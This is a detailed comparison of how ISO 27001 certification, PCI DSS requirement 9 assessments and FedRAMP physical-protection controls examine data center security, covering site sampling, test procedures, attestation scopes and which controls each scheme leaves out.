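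ISO/IEC advised auditors to make a "visual inspection" of entry controls, equipment placement, utilities and disposal, among others, because documents and interviews would not be sufficient. Its list of possible evidence includes attempts by the auditor to do what the controls prohibit. An auditor could, for example, try a cancelled badge at a reader, which is not among the tests listed in the Digital Realty report. The guide does not require this, though. The 2024 edition keeps the guide as an annex, still for information only, and the contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), still has a heading for visual inspection.

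People in the field disagree about how much attention auditors pay to controls in practice. According to a personal comment in ISO27001security's *Topic-specific policies*, auditors have only "a passing interest" in a company's risks and controls, enough to confirm that the management system is operating. CQI, a professional body for quality managers and auditors, emphasizes in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that the rules refer to controls at many points, from the calculation of audit time to the audit plan. These views are compatible because auditors must look at controls, but they treat them as evidence about the system, and a few hours a year do not allow for much depth. ISO/IEC notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect.

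The 2024 edition also made remote auditing easier by removing a rule that required a certification body to get its accreditation body's approval if remote work would exceed 30% of the planned on-site time. IAF lists this among the main changes, along with a new requirement that audit reports state how extensively auditors used remote methods and how effective those methods were. In *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, the security consultancy usd welcomes the removal of the rule because it saves companies travel time and costs.

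Remote auditing is reasonable for reviewing policies or training records. It is less suitable for inspecting a data center, because an auditor on a video call sees only the doors the person holding the camera chooses to show. A customer won't know how much of the audit was remote unless the company shares the audit report.

### Which buildings the auditors visit

If a company has many similar sites under one management system, auditors may not visit all of them. For x sites, IAF sets the minimum number of visits as a multiple of √x, rounded up.

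| Audit | Minimum with sampling | 25 data centers | 100 data centers | 25 data centers, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certification | √x | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Yearly surveillance | 0.6√x | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Renewal | 0.8√x | 4 | 8 | 25 |

The lower figure for renewal applies only if the system has proved effective over the three years. Otherwise the auditors visit as many sites as they did the first time, which is five for 25 data centers. Every year they also examine the central function, the part of the company that runs the system.

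Under the minimum, auditors of a company with 25 data centers make 11 visits in the first cycle: five in the initial audit and three in each of the two surveillance years. Even if they never visit the same data center twice, 14 go unvisited before renewal. Larger companies have a smaller share of their sites visited, because the initial sample is the square root of the number of sites. That is one site in five for a company with 25 sites and one in ten for a company with 100.

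At least a quarter of the sampled sites must be chosen at random. The certification body chooses the rest to be as different from one another as possible, considering factors such as size, complaints and the results of earlier audits. A building with a bad history is therefore more likely to get a visit. The company learns in advance which sites will be visited. The notice may be fairly short, but it must leave enough time to prepare.

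A purely random sample of five of the 25 buildings would be weak evidence about the other 20. If five buildings had the same fault, the auditors would have about a 29% chance of missing all of them (20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21). Eleven buildings would need to have the fault before the auditors had a 95% chance of visiting at least one of them.

Sampling relies on the company to check the other sites itself. IAF requires the company to include every site in its internal audits and to have a central function that can order corrections at any of them. If the outside auditors find that these internal checks work, they have some reason to trust the results for buildings they haven't seen. This works well for the IAF's own examples, franchise stores and bank branches. It also works for data center rules set by headquarters, such as who approves a badge. It works less well for walls, drains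 and loading docks, which differ between buildings. An internal auditor used to a door that doesn't close properly may also not report it.

The IAF allows auditors to sample sites only if they perform very similar activities. It also rules out sampling where the standard requires auditors to examine local conditions that vary, where a regulator or industry scheme requires an audit of each site, or where the client asks for one. Where sampling is not allowed, auditors visit every site at first certification and renewal. In each surveillance year they visit 30% of the sites, normally choosing different ones the second time.

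The rules for information security take precedence over this general rule and can be stricter. The 2007 edition required the certification body to audit every site with significant risks before granting the certificate, and to cover all sites in surveillance audits within a reasonable time. *Information sheet for the certification of organizations with multiple sites/legal entities* (2024), from the German certification body GUTcert, limits sampling under ISO 27001 to sites without increased risk and requires a yearly audit of high-risk sites. A data center full of customers' servers seems like a high-risk site, so an operator with 25 of them might get 25 visits a year from GUTcert. Under the 2007 rules, however, the client defined which risks counted as significant, so it had some influence over how many of its buildings the auditors would see.

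The minimum number of visits also depends on what counts as a site. IAF allows one site to include all the land on which a company operates at a given location. If the 25 data centers stood on five campuses, the company might have only five sites, and the minimum for first certification would fall from five visits to three. An auditor who visits a campus may walk through every building, but the formula doesn't require it.

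Companies have good reason to care about their worst site, because a major nonconformity at any one site blocks the certificate for all of them until the company corrects it. The company may not get around this by dropping the problem site from the scope during the audit. When auditors find a fault at one site, the company must also investigate whether others have it.

### The certificate that AWS publishes

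EY CertifyPoint, which is accredited by the Dutch Accreditation Council, issued AWS's certificate. A seven-page version (EY CertifyPoint, 2024) limits the scope to "specified services" of AWS and "specified facilities", together with the assets and locations that belong to those services. The certificate also covers affiliates that help provide the services. It refers to a statement of applicability, version 2023.02, dated September 12, 2023.

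AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* directs customers to the certificate for the list of Regions in scope. A Region is AWS's name for a group of data centers in one part of the world. AWS's *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with three new Regions* (2025) reports that EY CertifyPoint reissued the certificate on May 26, 2025 to add Thailand, Malaysia and a Region in Mexico, after an audit that produced no findings. The audit exceeded the IAF's minimum, which lets a certification body that samples sites decide to add new ones without auditing them first.

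A customer can use the certificate to check that its Region and the services it uses are in scope. But the customer cannot tell from a Region's name how many data centers it contains, and so cannot work out even the minimum number of visits, let alone which buildings the auditors entered. The IAF's rules call for the certification documents to include the name and address of every site. AWS's policy of keeping its locations confidential may not conflict with this, because ISO/IEC allows the certification documents to consist of several papers, and the addresses could be in one that AWS doesn't publish.

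Similarly, the certificate cites the statement of applicability only by version number, so a customer can't see from it whether AWS excluded a physical control or how strong each control is. The certificate also doesn't list minor nonconformities or the hours auditors spent on doors and generators. AWS's SOC 2 report is a better source for such details.

AWS's ISO 27001 certificate covers Outposts, a service in which AWS installs racks of its equipment in a customer's own building. The customer controls the doors, power and fire protection around the rack, so a company that runs its software on an Outpost in its basement can't use the certificate as evidence about the basement.

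Another standard, ISO/IEC 22237, grades the facility itself. It covers a data center's construction, power, cooling, cabling and security systems. It has four availability classes for power and cooling. The lowest permits a single supply path with no spare components, and the highest requires the supply to keep working through a fault. It also has four protection classes for the spaces inside, so a lobby and a server room in the same building can have different grades. A customer comparing two buildings could learn more from these classes than from two ISO 27001 certificates. But the classes mainly describe how the operator designed and equipped the building, so a server room in the highest class can still have a former employee's badge on its access list.

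## PCI DSS: how assessors test requirement 9 in a data center

PCI DSS gives a company less freedom than SOC 2 or ISO 27001 because it specifies many of the company's duties. For example, a company must keep its visitor logs for at least three months instead of choosing its own period. But the standard's purpose is narrower, and the physical security rules in requirement 9 are meant only to prevent the theft of payment card data.

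The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. It has the same requirements as version 4.0 from 2022, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) gave interested companies until July 20, 2026, to comment on version 4.0.1, so a revision may follow.

### Which rooms count

Requirement 9 refers to three kinds of place. The cardholder data environment (CDE) consists of the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any system with an unrestricted connection to those systems. A sensitive area, such as a server room, houses critical systems and is usually part of the CDE. The facility is the building or other premises around them.

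The PCI Security Standards Council lists data centers as an example of a sensitive area, so an operator has to treat a data hall that holds card data as one. The definition also includes rooms that house security management systems, such as the computer that controls the badge readers.

Companies must monitor the doors of sensitive areas and escort visitors throughout the cardholder data environment (CDE). The visitor log covers the whole facility. Requirement 9 doesn't call for a perimeter fence or guards, so a company could comply in an ordinary office building if it controlled access to the sensitive areas and the CDE.

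A smaller CDE is cheaper to assess, so companies have a reason to limit its size. A retailer with servers in ten data centers could move all its card data into one and isolate those systems from the rest of its network. The other nine buildings could then be outside the assessment, and the retailer's PCI DSS result would provide no evidence about them. Encrypting the data is generally not enough to take a system out of scope. The company must confirm its scope, including backup sites, every year, and the assessor checks it.

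### Doors, staff and visitors

The standard gives a testing procedure for each requirement. Assessors examine records, observe places and people, and interview staff.

| Requirement | What the company must do | How the assessor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Keep its policies for requirement 9 current and in use, and assign responsibility for each task | Read the documents and interview staff |
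| 9.2.1 | Have appropriate entry controls that restrict access to systems in the CDE | Observe the controls and interview staff |
| 9.2.1.1 | Monitor the doors of sensitive areas with cameras, an access control system or both; protect this equipment from tampering; review the data and keep it for three months | Observe the doors and equipment, and interview staff about the review and storage of data |
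| 9.2.2 | Restrict the use of network jacks in public areas | Observe the jacks and interview staff |
| 9.2.3 | Restrict access to network hardware, wireless access points and telecommunication lines | Observe the hardware and lines, and interview staff |
| 9.2.4 | Lock consoles (screens and keyboards attached directly to a server) in sensitive areas when nobody is using them | Watch an administrator try to log in |
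| 9.3.1 | Have procedures for identifying staff, changing and removing their access, and limiting who can use the badge system | Read the procedures, and observe the badges and the badge system |
| 9.3.1.1 | Give staff access to sensitive areas only if their job requires it, end it immediately when they leave, and recover or disable their keys and cards | Observe staff, interview managers and examine access lists |
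| 9.3.2 | Authorize visitors before they enter, escort them at all times, and give them badges that expire and look different from staff badges | Read the procedures, observe visitors, and examine badges and the badge system |
| 9.3.3 | Take back or deactivate visitor badges when visitors leave or the badges expire | Watch visitors leave and interview staff |
| 9.3.4 | Log each visitor's name and organization, the date and time, and who authorized the visit; keep the log for three months | Examine the logs and where the company stores them, and interview staff |

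Requirement 9.2.1 is as vague as the ISO 27001 control on entry, since both call for "appropriate" controls. Most of the other rules are specific enough that an outsider knows what to expect in a compliant building. In the SOC 2 report on Digital Realty, for example, staff escorted visitors "as needed", while PCI DSS requires an escort at all times in the CDE. Repair workers need an escort too, because anyone who doesn't normally have access to an area counts as a visitor there. Digital Realty allows one business day to cancel a badge, but PCI DSS requires companies to end access to sensitive areas immediately, which the PCI Security Standards Council defines as in real time or nearly so.

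Requirement 9 has some gaps. A company can comply without cameras if its access control system records entries and exits. Such a log shows whose badge opened the door, but not who was carrying it. The standard recommends but does not require checking a visitor's identity document against the name in the log and recording when the visitor left.

Some of the tests are also weaker than the rules. For people who have left, the assessor examines access lists to verify that the company has recovered or disabled their cards. This can show that a card is inactive on the day of the assessment, but it could still have worked for three weeks after its owner left. The assessor must also observe the process and ask staff whether they remove access immediately. Like Schellman's test at Digital Realty, though, the procedure doesn't mention comparing the date access was removed with the person's last day.

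No procedure in requirement 9 has the assessor try to talk past a guard or follow an employee through a door. Two procedures come close to trying to get past a control. In one, the assessor watches an administrator try to use a locked console. In the other, the assessor observes visitor badges in use to verify that they don't allow unescorted access, which is easiest to check by holding one up to a reader. Under requirement 11, companies must regularly test the security of their systems and networks, but PCI DSS doesn't require an equivalent test of their buildings.

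### Disks, tapes and paper

Requirement 9.4 covers media, meaning anything that holds card data, from a backup tape to a printed receipt.

| Requirement | What the company must do | How the assessor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4.1 | Secure all media physically, keep offline backups in a secure place and review that place's security every year | Read the procedures, examine logs and interview staff where the company stores backups |
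| 9.4.2 to 9.4.4 | Classify media by sensitivity, and approve, log and track any that leave the building | Read the procedures, examine logs and interview staff |
| 9.4.5 | Keep an inventory of electronic media and check it every year | Read the procedures, examine the inventory and interview staff |
| 9.4.6 | Shred, burn or pulp paper that the company no longer needs, and lock it up until then | Read the policy, observe the process and the containers, and interview staff |
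| 9.4.7 | Destroy electronic media that the company no longer needs, or make the data unrecoverable | Read the policy, observe the process and interview staff |

PCI DSS requires a stronger test of disposal than the one in the Digital Realty report, where Schellman read the policy and inspected one ticket. A PCI DSS assessor has to see how the company destroys a disk. Except for offline backups, the assessor only has to read the company's procedures to test the basic requirement to secure media. An assessor who did no more than that could miss a disk left in a corridor.

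Requirement 9.5, the last part of requirement 9, protects card terminals against tampering and replacement, such as when criminals attach hidden readers to terminals in shops. It isn't normally relevant to a data hall, because nobody pays by card there.

### Fire, power and cooling

Requirement 9 has no rules on fire protection, backup power or cooling, and none of the other eleven principal requirements is about keeping a service running. The standard is meant to protect card data, and a fire that destroys a server doesn't give anyone the card numbers stored on it. A merchant whose system is down loses sales, whereas stolen card numbers lead to fraud that also affects banks and card brands. The brands that founded the Council therefore probably had little reason to include rules on availability.

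The rule in requirement 9 that comes closest to covering power is that companies must protect their door monitoring equipment from being disabled. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the cameras and badge readers keep working in a power cut, but the testing procedure doesn't mention power. The rules on backup tapes in requirement 9.4 are about theft, and they don't require a company to make backups. A data center could therefore pass requirement 9 without spare generators. A customer that needs its service to stay up should look for a SOC 2 report that includes availability, or for a rating under ISO/IEC 22237.

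### How many badges the assessor checks

Some testing procedures mentioned samples until version 4.0 removed those references. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) explains that the removal helps assessors select samples that suit what they are testing. The old wording could have led assessors to think they had to sample wherever a procedure mentioned it, or that they couldn't sample anywhere else.

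Assessors now decide for each test whether to sample. The PCI Security Standards Council encourages them to test every item if software makes that quick. An assessor could therefore compare every active badge with personnel records.

Assessors who sample must choose from the complete population without influence from the company, include every variant, and select different items at each assessment. For recurring tasks, they should try to cover the whole period under assessment. They must also document why they chose the sampling method and sample size. The standard sets no minimum size, except that a sample must normally contain more than one item. A sample of two would be hard to justify in a large data center. If one in ten former employees still had a working badge, a random sample of two former employees would miss the problem 81% of the time (0.9²).

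The sampling rules are weakest for companies with a standard badge process, because the assessor may then use a smaller sample and is more likely to miss a building that ignores the process. The assessor must verify that the process works and should enlarge the sample on finding that it doesn't, but this only helps if the first sample includes the noncompliant building.

Customers usually can't judge an assessor's sampling because the attestation form they receive has no place for sample sizes or the reasoning behind them.

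### Results and exceptions

The assessor marks each requirement as in place, not applicable, not tested or not in place. An ISO 27001 auditor can accept a plan to correct a minor fault, but a PCI DSS assessor can't count a control as in place if the company has only scheduled it. One requirement that is not in place makes the whole result non-compliant, unless a law prevents the company from meeting it. This rule applies only to the requirements that the assessor tested, so a company can be compliant even if most of the standard was not applicable to it. A customer should read the table of findings before relying on a compliant result.

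A company that can't meet a requirement as written can use a compensating control. The company must have a legitimate technical or business reason, and the control must provide a similar level of defense and go beyond what PCI DSS already requires. Suppose an old badge system updates its readers only at midnight, so a person dismissed at noon could still open doors that afternoon. The company might post a guard at the door with a current list of people who have left. It couldn't offer the door's access log as the compensating control if it already relies on that log to meet 9.2.1.1. The assessor reviews each compensating control every year. A compensating control can't make up for a past failure, such as not keeping a visitor log in March.

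Version 4.0 added the customized approach, for companies that could follow a requirement but prefer to meet its objective in their own way. The objective for visitors is to keep them from going beyond their authorized access. Instead of escorting them, a company might propose electronic tags that track visitors and lock the doors ahead of anyone who strays. The company must first test the system to prove that it works, and the assessor then has to design a separate test because the standard doesn't provide one. The assessor could hardly judge the tags without trying to enter an unauthorized area with one, so an unusual control may get a more realistic test than an ordinary locked door.

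Both options are often misunderstood, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*. The customized approach suits companies with strong risk management, and companies that assess themselves with a questionnaire can't use it. An assessor who helped design a control may not assess it. This restriction matters more under the customized approach than under the ordinary rules, because the assessor also chooses the test.

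### The Telehouse attestation

Telehouse is a colocation provider, which means it rents out space, power and cooling for machines that its customers own. Its *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2025) covers five of its data centers in London and three in Paris. Telehouse doesn't handle card data and has no access to its customers' systems, but some customers probably keep card data in its buildings.

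The assessor, from Daisy Corporate Services, looked only at physical access controls and the related security documents. Requirements 1 to 8, 9.4, 9.5 and 11 were not applicable. That left 9.1 to 9.3, 10.7 (failures of critical security systems) and most of requirement 12 (security policies). The assessment didn't cover power, cooling or fire suppression, which Telehouse lists among its services.

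Such a narrow scope is common. Schellman has written advice for colocation providers whose assessments cover only the physical controls in requirements 9 and 10 and the related policies in 12. The *PCI DSS v3.2.1 Attestation of Compliance for Onsite Assessments* (2021) for Node4, another British provider, covers only requirements 9 and 12. Node4 left out its other managed services because customers were requesting PCI DSS evidence only for physical security.

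The assessor gathered all the evidence on the eight Telehouse data centers in scope between May 12 and May 15, 2025. That is an average of half a day per site, including time for reading policies and traveling between London and Paris. Half a day is enough to walk through a building, look at its doors and read some visitor logs, but probably not to establish whether staff followed the rules all year. The attestation names the sites but doesn't state how long the assessor spent at each.

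A more serious gap is that the attestation puts no system components in scope, not even the computers that run the badge readers and cameras. The assessor may have reasoned that Telehouse has no card data of its own, but the PCI Security Standards Council lists badge and camera systems among the components to which PCI DSS applies. Telehouse also acknowledges that a failure of either could affect the physical security of its customers' card data. Someone who broke into the badge system over the network might be able to give themselves access to every door. Requirements 6 and 8, which cover software updates and passwords, would help prevent this, but the assessor marked both as not applicable.

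The attestation also lists a legal exception because, according to Telehouse, French data protection law limits how long camera recordings can be kept to 30 days, less than the three months in requirement 9.2.1.1. The exception may have been unnecessary, since the requirement allows for legal limits and lets a company use access logs instead of video. The 30-day limit still matters to a customer in Paris who discovers a theft after six weeks, because the recording will be gone.

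One line of the form states that "Pulsant", another data center company, has demonstrated compliance, probably because someone reused an old form. The assessor and Telehouse's managing director both signed the form without correcting the mistake, though it doesn't affect the site's physical security.

### What the tenant must still prove

A tenant that keeps card data at Telehouse can use Telehouse's attestation as evidence for the doors, cameras and reception desks that Telehouse runs, much as a cloud customer uses AWS's attestation. The tenant is still responsible for the remaining requirements, so renting space there doesn't by itself make it compliant.

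| Part of PCI DSS | Telehouse's assessment | What the tenant must still show |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 to 9.3 | Covered | That it controls its own racks, consoles and network equipment, and that each of its people with access needs it |
| 9.4 | Not applicable | How it stores, tracks and destroys its disks, tapes and papers |
| 1 to 8, and 11 | Not applicable | Everything that applies to its systems, such as encryption, passwords and software updates |
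| 10 | Only 10.7 | That it logs and monitors access to its systems and card data |
| 12 | Mostly covered, for Telehouse's own policies | Its own policies, and its supervision of Telehouse as a supplier |

To supervise the host under requirement 12.8, the tenant must have a suitable agreement with it, record which of them is responsible for each requirement, and check the host's compliance status at least once a year. The tenant can meet 12.8 even if the host isn't compliant. But if the tenant relies on the host's doors to meet requirement 9, the host has to prove that those doors comply, either through its own yearly assessment or by taking part in each customer's assessment. The yearly assessment would be much easier for a host with hundreds of tenants. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) announced a new guide to these relationships.

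The PCI Security Standards Council expects hosts to share the attestation on request. It also lets customers ask for the relevant sections of the full Report on Compliance, although the host may black out confidential details. Those sections are a better source than the attestation for what the assessor examined at a particular building.

How much evidence a tenant has to add to Telehouse's attestation depends on the space it rents. Telehouse offers suites dedicated to one customer, where the badge reader at the door can keep out every other tenant. It also rents racks in shared suites, where the reader admits engineers from several companies who shouldn't have access to one another's servers. The attestation describes the readers on the suites but doesn't mention locks on the racks, so a tenant in a shared suite needs separate evidence showing that its rack is locked and who holds the keys.

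## FedRAMP: which NIST physical controls are required and which are left out

FedRAMP covers parts of a building that PCI DSS leaves out, such as fire suppression and water valves. On its older route, Rev5, a cloud provider takes its controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. This catalog is published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US government agencies. The catalog's building controls are the PE family, which Digital Realty matched its SOC 2 controls to.

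FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* lists all 22 controls and 29 enhancements in the NIST family. An enhancement makes a control stricter or broader and has its number in parentheses, so PE-3(3) is an enhancement of PE-3. Of these 51 entries, FedRAMP requires 10 at Class B, 19 at Class C and 26 at Class D. No class requires the other 25, which include round-the-clock guards and exit checks for stolen equipment.

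### Classes B, C and D

The classes replaced FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High levels in 2026. A class describes how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, whereas federal agencies use low, moderate and high to describe how much harm they would suffer if someone leaked or altered the information in a system, or if the system went down. FedRAMP warns agencies that a class doesn't indicate how secure a service is, and that classes aren't one-for-one replacements for the old levels.

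People in the business match the classes to the levels anyway. Coalfire, which assesses cloud services for FedRAMP, describes Class C as the replacement for Moderate, and a law firm's table on Mondaq pairs all three levels with classes. For physical controls, this is nearly right. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, lists its own PE controls for low, moderate and high systems in its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025). Its ten controls for low systems are the same ten that FedRAMP requires at Class B. The lists for higher levels differ in only a few entries. For example, FedRAMP requires automatic fire suppression from Class C up, while GSA requires it only for high systems.

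FedRAMP's warning is also hard to reconcile with its own lists, which require a Class D provider to address 16 more physical controls and enhancements than a Class B provider. But FedRAMP is right that a low class doesn't imply a poorly secured building. A provider with excellent physical security may choose Class B to avoid paying to produce more evidence.

Buildings can differ even within a class. The provider's Security Decision Record, which explains how it meets each control, must include at least the controls on the list. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the provider may also tailor those controls to put more or less weight on a particular aim, such as keeping the service available.

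Class A, which FedRAMP recommends as a starting point for providers new to the federal market, has no PE list. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, and a separate FedRAMP assessment is optional. FedRAMP's additional mandatory rules for Class A don't cover buildings. Since a company can leave availability out of its SOC 2 audit, a Class A service may have no audit evidence about its generators. FedRAMP considers the class adequate for pilots and uses with very low risk.

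The change from the old rules to the new ones will take several years.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | Providers may start using the 2026 rules |
| December 31, 2026 | Last day on which FedRAMP shows the old level names in parentheses after the classes |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory, with a grace period for existing services |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
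| December 31, 2028 | The 2026 rules expire |
| 2029 | Probably the latest that existing Rev5 certifications will end |

MAD Security's *FedRAMP's Biggest Terminology Change in Years* gives the date for the old names, and the rules' expiry date comes from a proposal FedRAMP published before finishing them. The other dates are in the rules themselves and in FedRAMP's June 2026 notice, *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)*. The notice let existing services stay under the old rules until their first assessment completed after January 1, 2027. The certification rules now use "started" instead of "completed", so a provider whose assessment is under way on that date may get almost another year under the old rules.

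The end of Rev5 particularly affects services that run their own data centers and physical security. FedRAMP described Rev5 as the best route for them in a preview of the rules from May 2026, but new applicants of this kind will have to use 20x from June 2027.

### What each class adds

| | Class B | Class C adds | Class D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | PE-2 and PE-3: a list of authorized people, checks and logs at entrances, escorts, and care of keys | PE-4: control of access to data cables | PE-3(1): a further check before anyone reaches the system itself |
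| Monitoring | PE-6 and PE-8: monitoring of entry, and reviews of access logs and visitor records | PE-6(1): intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment | PE-6(4): monitoring of the spaces that hold the system; PE-8(1): automated visitor records |
| Equipment | PE-16: control and records of components that enter or leave | PE-5: control of access to printouts and other output | PE-18: placement of equipment away from hazards and intruders |
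| Power | PE-12: emergency lighting | PE-9, PE-10 and PE-11: protection of power equipment, an emergency shutoff, and an uninterruptible supply | PE-11(1): an alternate supply for long outages |
| Fire | PE-13: detection and suppression with an independent energy source | PE-13(1) and PE-13(2): systems that activate automatically and notify people | Nothing |
| Climate and water | PE-14 and PE-15: limits on temperature, humidity or similar conditions, and working shutoff valves | Nothing | PE-14(2) and PE-15(1): alarms for harmful conditions and for water |
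| Other | PE-1: a policy and procedures | PE-17: rules for alternate work sites | Nothing |

The biggest differences concern power. Class B requires emergency lighting for exits and an independent energy source for the fire systems, but no backup power for the servers. A data center could therefore meet all ten Class B controls even if its servers went offline in every power cut.

At Class C, the provider needs an uninterruptible power supply, usually batteries, that lasts long enough either to shut the system down in an orderly way or to switch to a long-term source. The provider chooses which, and doesn't need a generator if it chooses shutdown. Class D requires an alternate supply that can keep essential functions going through a long outage, though staff may have to start it by hand. A second connection to the public grid might be enough, because no class requires PE-11(2), the separate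 enhancement for independence from outside power generation.

To protect against intruders, Class C mainly adds alarms and surveillance equipment, and Class D adds a further access check. A provider can control entry at the building's outer doors at Classes B and C, but at Class D it must also control access to chosen spaces around the system, for instance with a second badge reader at the data hall or a lock on the cage. The extra check would help most in a shared building, such as one of Telehouse's.

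Two of the nine controls added at Class C have little to do with a data hall. PE-5 mostly concerns output devices such as printers, and PE-17 covers places such as employees' homes.

Some controls outside the PE family also affect the building. All three classes include a control on wiping or destroying storage media, and Classes C and D include an alternate processing site away from the main one. Class D adds AU-6(6), on correlating computer logs with physical monitoring, which could help a provider notice a console login in a room that nobody had entered.

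### The 25 that no class requires

| Subject | Controls and enhancements that FedRAMP leaves out |
|---|---|
| Authorization | PE-2(1): access by position or role; PE-2(2): two forms of identification for visitors; PE-2(3): clearance, formal authorization or need for access to all the system's information before anyone enters without an escort |
| Entry and exit | PE-3(2): checks for removal of information or equipment; PE-3(3): guards at all hours; PE-3(4): lockable casings; PE-3(5): tamper protection; PE-3(7): physical barriers; PE-3(8): access vestibules |
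| Monitoring | PE-6(2): automated recognition of intrusions; PE-6(3): video surveillance; PE-20: tracking of equipment |
| Records and labels | PE-5(2): a link between output and the person who receives it; PE-8(3): limits on personal information in visitor records; PE-22: labels that show how sensitive the data on a machine may be |
| Power and lighting | PE-9(1): separate, redundant power cables; PE-9(2): voltage controls; PE-11(2): a self-contained power supply; PE-12(1): emergency lighting in all essential areas |
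| Fire and climate | PE-13(4): fire inspections; PE-14(1): automatic climate controls |
| Signals | PE-19 and PE-19(1): protection against leaks through electromagnetic signals; PE-21: protection against electromagnetic pulses |
| Location | PE-23: choice of site |

An operator may have any of these measures anyway. Google's guards patrol day and night, and its circle locks are a form of access vestibule, an entrance that holds a person between two closed doors. FedRAMP's lists are minimums, so a provider can also add any of the 25 to its Security Decision Record. But a customer can't tell from the class alone whether a building has them.

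Without PE-3(3), a Class D building could have guards during office hours and only card readers at night. The provider would still have to detect and respond to incidents under PE-6, perhaps with alarms that alert a security company in the next town. That could work against a curious passer-by, but it would work less well against thieves with power tools, who only need to finish before someone arrives.

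Exit checks are meant to catch an insider who carries out a disk. PE-16 applies at every class and requires the provider to authorize and record components that leave, but a technician stealing a disk won't report it. A search at the door might find it. The omission of exit checks matters less if the data on the disk is encrypted, and all three classes include a control on encrypting stored data. However, a thief could still take the service down by removing a part.

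Tamper protection under PE-3(5) means technology that detects or prevents changes to hardware, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens a server. FedRAMP partly covers tampering through two supply chain controls instead. SR-9, on tamper resistance and detection, applies at Class D, and SR-10, on inspection of systems or components, applies at every class.

FedRAMP requires surveillance equipment at Classes C and D through PE-6(1), but it leaves out PE-6(3), which would require the provider to decide which areas to film, review the recordings at set intervals and keep them for a set time. Under PE-6(1) alone, guards could watch live video without recording it. Digital Realty's SOC 2 control, which requires footage to be kept for 90 days, would be more useful to a customer who needs to know what happened in a corridor two months ago.

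FedRAMP also leaves out PE-13(4), which would require qualified inspectors to check for fire hazards at set intervals and the provider to fix any problems they find by a deadline. PE-13 requires the provider to maintain its fire systems but doesn't specify who should inspect them. Local fire codes may well require an inspection, but a FedRAMP assessor isn't specifically required to look for the inspector's report. Schellman did look for such reports at Digital Realty, but didn't describe what was in them.

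PE-19 and PE-21 address threats that are unlikely to affect an ordinary customer. PE-19 covers the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, which an eavesdropper can sometimes use to reconstruct information. This takes special equipment and a position fairly close to the machine, so it is mainly a concern for organizations that expect spies. PE-21 covers electromagnetic pulses strong enough to damage electronics.

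The omission of PE-23 is harder to explain. It requires an organization to consider physical and environmental hazards, which would include floods and earthquakes, when it plans a site. For existing buildings, the organization only has to consider those hazards in its risk management strategy, which would cost very little. PE-18, at Class D, covers the position of equipment inside the building. It could keep servers out of a basement that floods, but it doesn't cover whether the building itself is on a flood plain. A provider may consider such hazards in its general risk assessment, which every class requires.

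### Who fills in the blanks

These controls leave many details blank. PE-8 requires a provider to keep visitor records for an "organization-defined time period", and PE-14 requires "organization-defined acceptable levels" of temperature, humidity or other conditions. In NIST's system, an organization fills in these blanks, called organization-defined parameters, according to its needs, unless a law, policy or standard already prescribes a value.

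FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks, which gave all providers the same minimum. In its June 2026 notice, it said it was removing the vast majority of these values, and its current list has no FedRAMP value or guidance for any of the 51 PE entries. Each provider now has to set its own values based on what it actually does, and document them in its Security Decision Record for FedRAMP and the agencies to review.

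FedRAMP gives two reasons. Many of the old values came from the defense and homeland security departments, before those departments used commercial cloud services, so they often didn't suit how such services work. The values had also become a ceiling on what providers documented. If FedRAMP required a task every 30 days, almost every provider documented 30 days, even if it did the task daily.

The second reason explains why the documents understated what good providers did. But a provider that does a task daily could always have written that down, and the new rules don't require it to do the task more often. A provider that acted every 30 days only because FedRAMP required it can now choose 90. Whether an agency notices will depend on how closely it reads the record. In this respect, Rev5 has become more like SOC 2, where each company writes its own controls, but Rev5 still fixes the list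 of subjects, and the provider must fill in every blank.

PCI DSS, by contrast, still specifies how long to keep visitor logs and how quickly to remove access. PE-2 requires providers to remove people from the access list "when access is no longer required", but it sets no deadline and has no blank where one could be filled in.

### PE-3 as an example

PE-3, on physical access control, has more blanks to fill in than most controls. GSA's guide shows how the agency filled them in for its own systems, including those that contractors run for it.

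| What PE-3 requires | What the organization decides | GSA's choice |
|---|---|---|
| a. Check people's authorization at entrances and exits | Which entrances and exits, and whether to use devices, guards or both | Entrances and exits that two senior officials approve; devices and guards on GSA premises |
| b. Keep access logs | For which entrances and exits | Those that the officials approve |
| c. Control access to public areas of the building | With which measures | Measures that the officials approve |
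| d. Escort visitors and control what they do | In which circumstances | Circumstances that the officials approve |
| e. Secure keys, combinations and other access devices | Nothing | No blank to fill |
| f. Keep an inventory of access devices | Which devices, and how often to check | Devices that the officials approve, every year |
| g. Change keys and combinations | How often | At least once a year |

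GSA filled several of the blanks by naming who decides instead of stating a rule. This is sensible because buildings differ, but an outsider who reads the completed text still can't tell when a visitor needs an escort. A cloud provider could do the same in its Security Decision Record, and an agency would then have to ask what was decided.

Parts e and f cover master keys, for which the Digital Realty report lists no test. Part g requires an organization to change keys at set intervals "and/or" when someone loses a key or leaves, so the organization could arguably follow the schedule and do nothing when a key is lost between changes.

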